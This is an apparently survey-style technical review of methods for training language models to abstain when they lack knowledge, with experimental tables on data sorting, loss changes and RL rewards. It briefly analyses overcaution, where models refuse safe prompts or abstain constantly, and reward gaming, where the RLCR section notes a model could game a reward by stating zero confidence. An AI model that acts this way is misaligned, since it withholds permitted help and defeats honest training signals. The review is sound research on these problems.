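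Refusal training based on a model's own mistakes may therefore teach it to represent what it knows. But Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways, and Kazei didn't train the same model with and without knowledge probing. A more direct test would be to train one model on labels from another model's mistakes, then ask both models questions that only one can answer. The trained model would tend to abstain on questions the other model couldn't answer if it relied on cues, but on questions it couldn't answer itself if it detected its own ignorance.

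## Does sorting the training data into categories help?

Sorting facts by how well the model knows them modestly improves accuracy, a result several researchers have found independently. Sorting refusal examples by reason or by kind of error is mainly useful for finding gaps in the data, because a model trained to abstain on one kind of question often still fabricates answers to others.

### Facts the model half knows

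HighlyKnown facts look like the safest training data because a model can't learn to guess from them. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets, each drawn from a single SLiCK category, and on a set with the natural mixture of all four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All questions, best point | MaybeKnown questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
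|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown ones, mostly because the model scored almost 10 points higher on MaybeKnown test questions. A likely reason is that training on MaybeKnown questions reinforces whatever helps the model retrieve facts it would otherwise sometimes miss, while the model has little to learn from HighlyKnown questions because it already answers them correctly under every prompt.

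The natural mixture did just as well at the best stopping point, even though more than half of its facts were WeaklyKnown or Unknown. Including some MaybeKnown facts therefore seems to be enough, and sorting matters more in longer training runs. WeaklyKnown facts, which remain after a filter that removes only Unknown facts, were also risky. After 50 epochs on them, the model answered only 73.5% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, down from 95.0% at the best stopping point.

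These results come from one model, but Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with five Llama models in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They sorted facts by how often the original model completed them correctly, sampling ten completions for each of 21 wordings. They then trained for one epoch on 1,920 facts from a single category. The scores below are average accuracies over five groups of test questions, one for each category.

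| Correct completions before training | Llama 3 8B, same topics | Llama 3 8B, new topics | Llama 3 70B, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 46.2 | 40.8 |
| Up to 25% | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| 25–50% | 57.5 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| 50–75% | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| Over 75% | 53.9 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Training on the middle category worked best for both models. This could be an effect of the scoring, because on familiar topics each version of the 8-billion-parameter model did best on the test questions that resembled its own training data, and the middle category is the closest to all the others. But the middle category still came first when the groups were weighted by their number of questions, with about 44% correct compared with 42% for the runner-up.

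### Famous subjects and obscure ones

Sampling hundreds of answers per fact takes a lot of compute. A subject's popularity is an easier way to estimate what a model knows, because models usually know more about subjects that appear often in their pretraining text. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) split questions into two halves by the popularity of each subject's Wikipedia page.

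In their most controlled test, every training question had one of three answers: USA, soccer or actor. The two training sets differed only in how famous their subjects were. One asked for the occupation of Vanessa Angel, for instance, and the other asked about Edwin Wallock, a far more obscure actor. All the test questions had other answers, so repeating a training answer couldn't help. Llama 7B got 44.5% of them right after training on famous subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

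The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as the test included less popular questions. Training on famous subjects therefore gave better answers about obscure ones than training on data matched to the test.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this through attention. A model can answer an occupation question by using the name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation. They analysed a network with a single attention layer, where each training step changes the attention to names in proportion to

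r(name) − r(question word)

The relevance r of a token t is

r(t) = (φ(a) − f) · Wφ(t)

Here φ(a) represents the correct answer, f contains the probabilities the model currently gives to all answers, and Wφ(t) contains the scores the token contributes to those answers.

Suppose the correct answer is "actor" and the model gives actor, singer and writer probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then φ(a) − f is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). If the word "occupation" contributes scores of 2, 1 and 1, its relevance is 0.5. If a famous name contributes scores of 4, 0 and 0, its relevance is 2, which is higher than 0.5, so training on it increases attention to names. If an obscure name contributes 0.2, 0 and 0, its relevance is only 0.1, so training on it reduces that attention. The questions about both names contain the word "occupation", so the change carries over to every other occupation question.

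As predicted, Llama 7B attended less to names after training on obscure subjects. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on data about invented people.

Preferring famous subjects may be compatible with the advantage of half-known facts, because the famous half of the training data probably contained many facts that Llama 7B knew imperfectly. Before fine-tuning, the model answered only 20% of the test questions correctly. A random half of the data also did nearly as well as the famous half on two larger question sets, much as the natural mixture did for PaLM 2-S.

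Mixtures don't always do so well. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* also reports that, on MMLU history questions, Llama 7B scored 61.4% after training on the half it knew best and 58.8% after training on everything. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) likewise found that LLaMA-7B did best with known facts, worse with a mixture and worst with unknown facts alone. The common finding is that training only on obscure or unknown facts is a poor choice.

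### Six reasons not to answer

All of these experiments trained models to answer. Refusal examples need different categories, because a question can lack a good answer for reasons unrelated to what a particular model knows. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, distinguishes six reasons. The questions below are invented, except the one about leopards, which comes from *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

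| Reason | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? | There is no record of it |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Leopards don't have wings |
| Stale information | Who is the mayor of Hamburg now? | The answer may have changed since training |
| Subjective question | Is Bergen nicer than Oslo? | It depends on what the user likes |
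| Missing context | A train leaves at noon. When does it arrive? | The journey time is missing |
| Unclear intent | How big is Georgia? | Ask whether the user means the country or the US state |

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists CoCoNot, a dataset from Brahman and colleagues (2024), as a source of questions for three of these categories: unknown answers, subjective questions and stale information.

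Labels of this kind take less work to produce than labels based on a model's mistakes. Winged leopards are a false premise for every model, so a designer can reuse the example without sampling any answers. Only the stale category depends on the model, because training data ends at different times for different models.

The categories also show why one stock phrase isn't enough. "I don't know" suits the question about the first word, but the leopard question needs a correction and the Georgia question needs a follow-up. A model that learned the same phrase for all six would leave out information it has.

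However, none of these categories covers the question of where Benedict is. The question is clear, its premise is true and the answer is on record, but the model doesn't have it. Training on data sorted by reason could reduce this kind of fabrication only if the model learned something more general than the reasons in that data.

### Training on terms that don't exist

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, used questions about invented terms to try to teach models to notice when they have no information. They argue that refusal training based on a model's mistakes ties abstention to particular facts, whereas a model can learn only this general skill from questions about terms that don't exist.

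One question in the HypoTermInstruct dataset asks how bad publicity affects a company's reputation during an "information cascade flux", a made-up term. The target answer is an explanation of publicity followed by a statement that the model has no information about the term. Other questions contain only real terms and have ordinary answers.

The researchers looked for the invented terms with three search engines and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, to make sure the terms were absent from pretraining data. This cut the list from 909 terms to 676. Three large models then wrote the answers, following an instruction that marked the invented term as unknown. The researchers kept an answer only if it admitted ignorance of the invented term without denying that the real one existed. This left 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions.

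For the experiment, they took one answer per question from 16 of the 20 topics, which gave 8,961 examples. The control models trained on 68,856 ordinary instruction examples, and the others trained on the same number with 13% replaced by HypoTermInstruct examples. The researchers repeated this with 100 random combinations of training settings on each of four models, for 800 runs in total. "Base" models have had only pretraining, and "instruct" models are the developers' own fine-tuned versions. The table shows the median change in points.

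| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | Gemma 3 4B, base | Gemma 3 4B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| Factual precision | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| MMLU accuracy | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Safety score | −1.87 | −0.58 | −2.29 | −0.46 |
| Admitted ignorance of real terms | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.84 | +1.41 |

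Gemma learned to handle new invented terms, including terms from topics that weren't in its training data. Its score on that task rose by about 25 points, but its factual precision rose by less than one point on requests such as writing a biography, where nothing in the prompt is invented. The smaller gain is statistically reliable and doesn't come from much shorter answers, but it is far too small to show that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

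Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel present two models' biographies of the singer Liam Payne as evidence of transfer. Both models wrongly called him an actor. The control model then invented a film career and made 49 claims, of which about 10% were true. The other model stopped after 12 claims, of which 83% were true. These biographies come from the two matched runs with the largest difference in score, so they show the best case.

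The drawbacks were also mostly small. Models admitted ignorance of real terms slightly more often, but they ignored the terms altogether less often, so they gave more substantive answers overall. The clearest drawback was that the base models became less safe. The researchers suggest that the data taught these models to be helpful whenever they were certain, and it contained no refusals of harmful requests to balance that.

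They also located the direction in the models' hidden states that separates real terms from invented ones. It was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates easy questions from hard ones, with an average cosine of no more than 0.02. They conclude that the training left the models' knowledge intact. But the same result would appear if the models had learned to spot made-up names and nothing about the limits of their knowledge. The near-zero cosine is weak evidence either way, because two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden state typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

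### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

An assistant usually also has to refuse dangerous requests, and training for one kind of refusal affects the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined CRaFT, the refusal training method from Zhu and colleagues, with safety training on the FalseReject dataset. FalseReject teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that it might otherwise refuse.

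CRaFT alone raised the share of safe prompts that Llama 3 8B refused from 26% to 60%. When the researchers added the safety training, the result depended heavily on the order:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Knowledge first, then safety | 61.8% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 69.4% |
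| Safety first, then knowledge | 46.6% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 74.8% | 95.4% |
| Both sets shuffled together | 55.4% | 37.9% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 70.8% |

When safety training came first, the model refused three-quarters of the safe prompts and lost 16 points on MMLU. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B followed the same pattern. Qwen refused 66% of safe prompts with safety training first, compared with 18% when the order was reversed, and Gemma refused 84%, compared with 32%.

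Son and colleagues suggest that safety training followed by knowledge training suppresses answers in general. A simpler explanation may be that CRaFT makes the model too cautious, and the FalseReject examples that call for an answer can correct this only if the model sees them alongside the CRaFT data or after it. Training on shuffled data supports this explanation, since it produced almost as few needless refusals as the best order. If so, it would be better to finish with data that includes harmless requests and full answers, and a safety dataset made up only of refusals might do harm in the final stage.

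The study also shows why the two kinds of refusal interfere. The researchers wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In a group, one prompt might request the phone number of a fictional target, which the model can't know, and another might request the number of a real but private target, which it shouldn't reveal. Each is paired with a similar prompt that the model can answer. The change in hidden state from the answerable prompt to the refused one was similar for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they matched best.

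A probe trained to recognise safety refusals correctly classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts. A probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The reason for refusing could be distinguished only in the last few layers. Models therefore seem to have a signal shared by both kinds of refusal, which refusal training can strengthen without making the model better at judging when to refuse. That would explain why CRaFT increased refusals of safe prompts so much, while HypoTermInstruct barely improved biographies.

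### Wrong answers built on real associations

Designers can also sort a model's wrong answers by what produced them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. An unassociated error has little to do with the name in the question, as when a model with no information about Brenda Johnston answers that she was born in Portland. If the model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is associated, because it comes from a strong learned link between Obama and Chicago that doesn't answer the question.

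To sort the errors automatically, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of its answers changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular of three groups of subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

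They then ran refusal training on 1,000 errors of one kind, together with 1,000 correct answers that the model was meant to keep giving. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse when it had a false association than when it had the right answer.

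After training on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated errors.

If the first model's refusal rates applied to the full set of questions, wrong answers would fall from about 71 to 19 per hundred questions, and correct ones from 29 to 20. Associated errors would rise from 16% of the wrong answers to 43%. A designer who looked only at the total number of wrong answers would miss that many of the remaining errors would be false claims about famous subjects, which users have little reason to doubt.

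Cheang and colleagues trace the difference to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. When the model has little information about a name, this state mostly reflects the wording of the question. In layer 25, the states behind unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with each other, compared with about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers, because there each name had moved the state in its own direction. Unassociated errors thus form a cluster that the model can learn to refuse. Associated errors are scattered among the correct answers, so a rule learned from some of them doesn't cover the rest.

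Probes of the hidden state were also worse at detecting associated errors. The best probe ranked an unassociated error as more suspect than a correct answer 93% of the time, but an associated error only 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject were no better than chance at distinguishing associated errors from correct answers.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because the researchers identified these errors by their dependence on the name, and correct answers also depend on it. The researchers acknowledge this in the case of attention. They also disrupted the hidden states directly, with similar results for associated errors and correct answers.

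Grouping refusal examples therefore works best when the model already represents the members of a group similarly to each other and differently from the questions it should answer. Questions about unfamiliar names meet that condition, and questions about invented terms do too, at least for Gemma. A high abstention rate on new examples from the same group shows only that the model has learned that group. A designer can test whether it has learned more by leaving one kind of question out of the training data and testing on it. Training on associated errors does little for unassociated errors, and vice versa, so both fail this test.

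Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that false associations cause the problem in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They trained small models from scratch on invented people and controlled how well a surname predicted facts such as birthplace, just as a real surname ending in "kov" suggests Russia. They then taught the models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in the data but had similar names. As the surnames became better predictors, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and also recalled fewer facts about known ones. Only the strength of the link varied, so it must have caused both declines. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

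In the same paper, larger models, including GPT-5, gave more confident and consistent answers when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is a problem for methods such as CRaFT that select refusal examples by uncertainty, because they will tend to discard associated errors before refusal training begins. Keeping these errors may not help much either, given the 33% refusal rate after training only on them. Cheang and colleagues instead recommend checking answers against outside sources such as retrieved documents or a separate fact-checker.

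## Can the training objective itself reward abstention?

A training objective can reward abstention directly. Reinforcement learning with a separate score for "I don't know" has cut wrong answers by more than half, and has usually reduced correct answers by much less. Changes to the loss in supervised fine-tuning have brought smaller gains, and some lower a model's confidence without teaching it to abstain.

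### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing after fine-tuning partly because the most influential tests reward it. These tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but under its instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

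The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer only when p, its chance of being right, is higher than the threshold t.

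Take a model with a 60% chance of naming the capital of Toledo District correctly. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and the model should answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and the model should abstain. (The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which actually corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

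Some exams, including India's JEE, already work this way. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Their argument is about tests, but an RL reward is also a score, so we can use the same arithmetic to predict what a model will learn from it.

They also reject the claim that fabrication is inevitable. They prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text must get some facts wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. But a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate anything. Its probabilities wouldn't match the training text, so a developer who wants this behaviour has to train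 for a different objective.

### An extra token for "I don't know"

The standard supervised loss puts the whole target on the correct next token, however little the model knows. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token to the vocabulary that only means "I don't know" (IDK). When the model's most probable token is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token, and the loss becomes

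−(1 − λ) log p(correct token) − λ log p(IDK)

with

λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) ÷ p(most probable token))

When the model already ranks the correct token first, λ is 0 and the loss is the usual −log p(correct token) plus −log(1 − p(IDK)). The second term discourages needless use of the IDK token.

Suppose the correct next token is "Hubbard", and the model gives it a probability of 10% but gives "Louisiana" 40%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.10/0.40) = 0.375. The target is 62.5% "Hubbard" and 37.5% IDK, so training raises the probability of both. The factor of ½ ensures that the correct token keeps at least half of the target.

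This method needs no questions or labels. Cohen and colleagues used it to continue the pretraining of Mistral 7B on a billion tokens of ordinary text, and then asked the model to complete factual sentences. They compared it with a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and abstains unless more than half fall into one group. Their precision and recall figures imply these results per hundred questions:

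| Method | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | PopQA, correct | PopQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 52.5 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| IDK token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

With the IDK token, the model lost no correct answers on TriviaQA but over two-fifths of them on PopQA. Sampling gave almost the same number of correct answers and only a few more wrong ones, which suggests that most of the uncertainty the token signals was already detectable in the original model's answers. The token's main advantage is that the model has to answer only once.

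Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to supervised fine-tuning in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*. Their method, SEAL, uses the same formula to set the rejection token's share of the target and includes the same penalty for needless rejection in the loss.

SEAL differs mainly in how the model uses the token afterwards. In the main experiments, the model never outputs it. SEAL uses beam search, which develops eight candidate answers at once, and chooses the one with the highest value of

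log p(answer) − average over tokens of log(1 ÷ (1 − p(reject)))

SEAL therefore steers the model towards wording that it is less likely to reject, but the model still answers every question.

Huang and colleagues trained three models on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. They report average relative gains over standard SFT of 8.6% on short answers and 10.8% on long ones. The table gives the actual scores, with short-answer accuracy averaged over four question sets.

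| Model | Short answers, standard SFT | Short answers, SEAL's loss only | Short answers, full SEAL | Biography precision, standard SFT | Biography precision, SEAL's loss only | Biography precision, full SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5 | 31.5 | 32.4 | 18.1 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 37.1 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

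The new loss alone accounts for roughly 40% to 55% of the gain on short answers. Some of the rest may come from beam search itself, since the competing methods used greedy decoding.

Once the model ranks the correct token first, λ falls to 0 and the loss trains the model towards that token much as standard SFT does. If the model sees the same unknown fact many times, SEAL's loss may therefore only delay its learning that fact. This matters because Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples do most of their harm in later epochs, and SEAL's experiments ran for only three epochs.

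SEAL also has a version that can abstain. The model is allowed to output the rejection token, and when it does, a program discards the answer and prompts the model for a refusal. Huang and colleagues checked the token's probability on 500 PopQA questions. It was among the three most probable next tokens for 78% of unknown questions, and its probability was below 10% for 75% of known ones. They report that this version answered more known questions correctly and refused more unknown ones than R-Tuning did.

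### Penalising confidence in doubtful claims

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change the loss only for tokens that state facts. Their method requires training answers with the factual claims marked and a risk score from 0 to 1 for each sentence, where a higher score means weaker support. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on the higher score. The loss is

L = L_SFT + λ × (1 ÷ N) Σ αₜ × (−log(1 − pₜ))

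Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the training answer's token at position t, and N is the number of tokens in factual claims. The added term grows as pₜ approaches 1, so it discourages certainty. The weight αₜ equals the sentence's risk score if the token belongs to a factual claim, is the model's first choice, and would remain the first choice if its probability fell in proportion to the risk. Otherwise, αₜ is 0.

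Suppose that, in the claim that Ilse Marren named 14 species of moss, the model gives "14" a probability of 80% and the most likely alternative 10%. With a risk of 0.3, the probability of "14" would fall by 30% to 56%, and the alternative's would rise to 22%. The penalty applies because "14" would still be more likely. With a risk of 0.7, "14" would fall to 24% and the alternative would rise to 38%, so there is no penalty.

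Xu and colleagues included this rule to avoid training the model towards a different answer that nobody has checked. However, the rule can exempt the most doubtful claims, and a claim with a risk of 1 never meets the third condition. PRISM also doesn't train the model to abstain. The rule is meant to keep the doubtful token ranked first, so a model that always outputs its most probable token may still state the claim.

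PRISM's average score on three factual tests was 0.5 points higher than standard SFT's for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues also tested SEAL without beam search. It scored about 1 point lower than standard SFT for Qwen3-4B, 2 points higher for Qwen3-8B and the same for Llama 3.1 8B.

These tests provide little evidence about parametric knowledge, because two of them gave the models five retrieved passages with each question and the other measured whether a supplied text supported the output. The smallest gain may also be due to chance. When the researchers varied λ on Qwen3-4B, the factual average showed no clear trend. It was 74.0 with no penalty, 73.7 at λ = 0.01, 74.5 at 0.1, 73.8 at 0.5 and 74.1 at 1.

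### Preferring the more factual answer

Preference training can make fabrication worse if the people who rank the answers like confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their choices inherit this preference. The DPO loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) ÷ p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p_ref(rejected))])

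where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, p_ref is the probability under the frozen reference model, and β is a scaling factor. Truth doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects training only through the choice of which answer to prefer.

FactTune (Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses fact-checking to decide which answer the model should prefer. The model answers the same request several times, and a program ranks the answers by comparing them with a reference answer or by calculating their FActScore. If one answer about Marren has three true claims out of four and another has only one, DPO trains the model to prefer the first. FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds preference training for factuality after its supervised stage.

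Huang and colleagues used FactTune and FLAME as baselines for SEAL. FactTune raised average accuracy on short answers by only 0.2 to 0.6 points over standard SFT. It raised biography precision by 1.2 points for two models and lowered it by 0.9 for the third. Their version of FLAME lowered short-answer accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but it covered only the supervised stage, so this result is weak evidence against the full method.

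Fact-checked preferences don't necessarily reward abstention either. A reply of "I don't know" makes no claims to check, so its rank depends on how the checker scores such answers. If the checker counts a refusal as fully supported, as the FActScore version used by Becker and colleagues does, a refusal ranks above any biography with even one mistake. If it scores a refusal as 0, a biography with one true claim and ten false ones ranks above the refusal.

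Xu and colleagues describe two later methods, both from 2025, that use more detailed signals. APEFT builds preferences from individual claims instead of whole answers. UAlign adds estimates of the model's uncertainty to the training objective so that training can account for what the model knows.

### Three scores instead of two

RL can score abstention directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula from Kalai and colleagues, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

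They trained with GRPO, an RL method that samples a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.375, so the abstention has an advantage of +0.44 and becomes more likely. If five answers are correct and two are wrong, the average is +0.375 and the abstention's advantage is −0.44. The same rewards encourage abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on those it usually gets right, so questions don't need to be labeled as known or unknown in advance.

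Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. Abstentions and wrong answers then always have the same advantage, so the model has no reason to prefer an abstention, and in their experiment it almost stopped abstaining early in training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as average percentages over four question sets:

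| Training | No documents, correct | No documents, wrong | No documents, abstained | With documents, correct | With documents, wrong | With documents, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Standard SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RL, two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
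| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, training with the three-valued reward led to 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than training with the two-valued one, but also 6 fewer correct answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it led to 58 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer correct ones. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank the two-valued reward first for both models, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe.

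For Llama, TruthRL also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning, with and without documents. However, this version of R-Tuning used "I don't know" as the target answer only for questions the model got wrong in all 256 sampled answers. A question the model answered correctly even once kept its ordinary answer, so the training data still encouraged many poor guesses.

### Rewarding honest confidence

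RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), asks the model to give its confidence along with its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate a probability forecast was.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

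p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. The first term, c, is also necessary. Without it, a model could give an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and receive the maximum reward every time. With it, an honest model earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting the true probability. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, without reducing accuracy.

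RLCR trains a model to attach a confidence to each guess, and a person or program can then decide whether to use the guess. It doesn't teach the model to abstain, because a guess with an honestly stated confidence never has a negative average reward. A false answer marked "10% sure" isn't quite a fabricated claim, but numerical confidence can sound odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

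### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

For a question with missing information, the most useful reply explains what is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that defines x by the equation cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y, without ever saying what y is. Their reward depends on whether the question has an answer:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
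|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a correct explanation | 1 |

A reply in the right format always earns another point. A 3-billion-parameter model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference.

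Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on about 4,600 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it with GRPO on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table gives percentages on their own test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Answerable, correct | Answerable, abstained | Unanswerable, abstained | Unanswerable, abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
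| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Both stages, no reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

The small model abstained on more unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and explained more of them correctly, but it did much worse on answerable ones. Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. The reward for explanations added only 5 points in the last column, mainly because the model abstained more often. The share of abstentions with a correct explanation rose from 78% to 81%. Training on unanswerable questions mattered far more, since without it the model abstained on only 4% of them.

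Abstain-R1 penalises abstention on questions that have a recorded answer. When asked where Benedict is, for example, a model earns −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong guess. A model that recognises the question as answerable should therefore guess, even if it has no idea of the answer. The reward does teach the model to recognise faulty questions. To also encourage abstention when the model doesn't know the answer, a designer could keep the reward for explanations and penalise wrong answers more than abstentions.

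### Noisy scores and constant abstention

If the training objective favors abstention too strongly, a model may abstain all the time. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, needless abstentions rose from 20% to 36% and accuracy fell from 57% to 46%. The IDK token also failed on the two smallest models that Cohen and colleagues tested (70 and 160 million parameters), and the share of questions they answered correctly collapsed.

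TruthRL shows that a model can also abstain too little. Under its three-valued reward, a model that always abstains scores 0. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, TruthRL's version of Llama answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% wrongly without documents, for a score of −7.7. It abstained on three-quarters of the questions but would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

Errors in the scoring can make constant abstention the best policy. Suppose a program that checks answers marks 10% of correct answers as wrong. With a threshold of 90%, an answer marked wrong loses 9 points. A model that is certain to be right then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining, and any less certain answer scores below zero if the checker never accepts wrong answers. With a threshold of 50%, the same model scores 0.8. The threshold therefore has to stay below the share of correct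 answers that the checker accepts.

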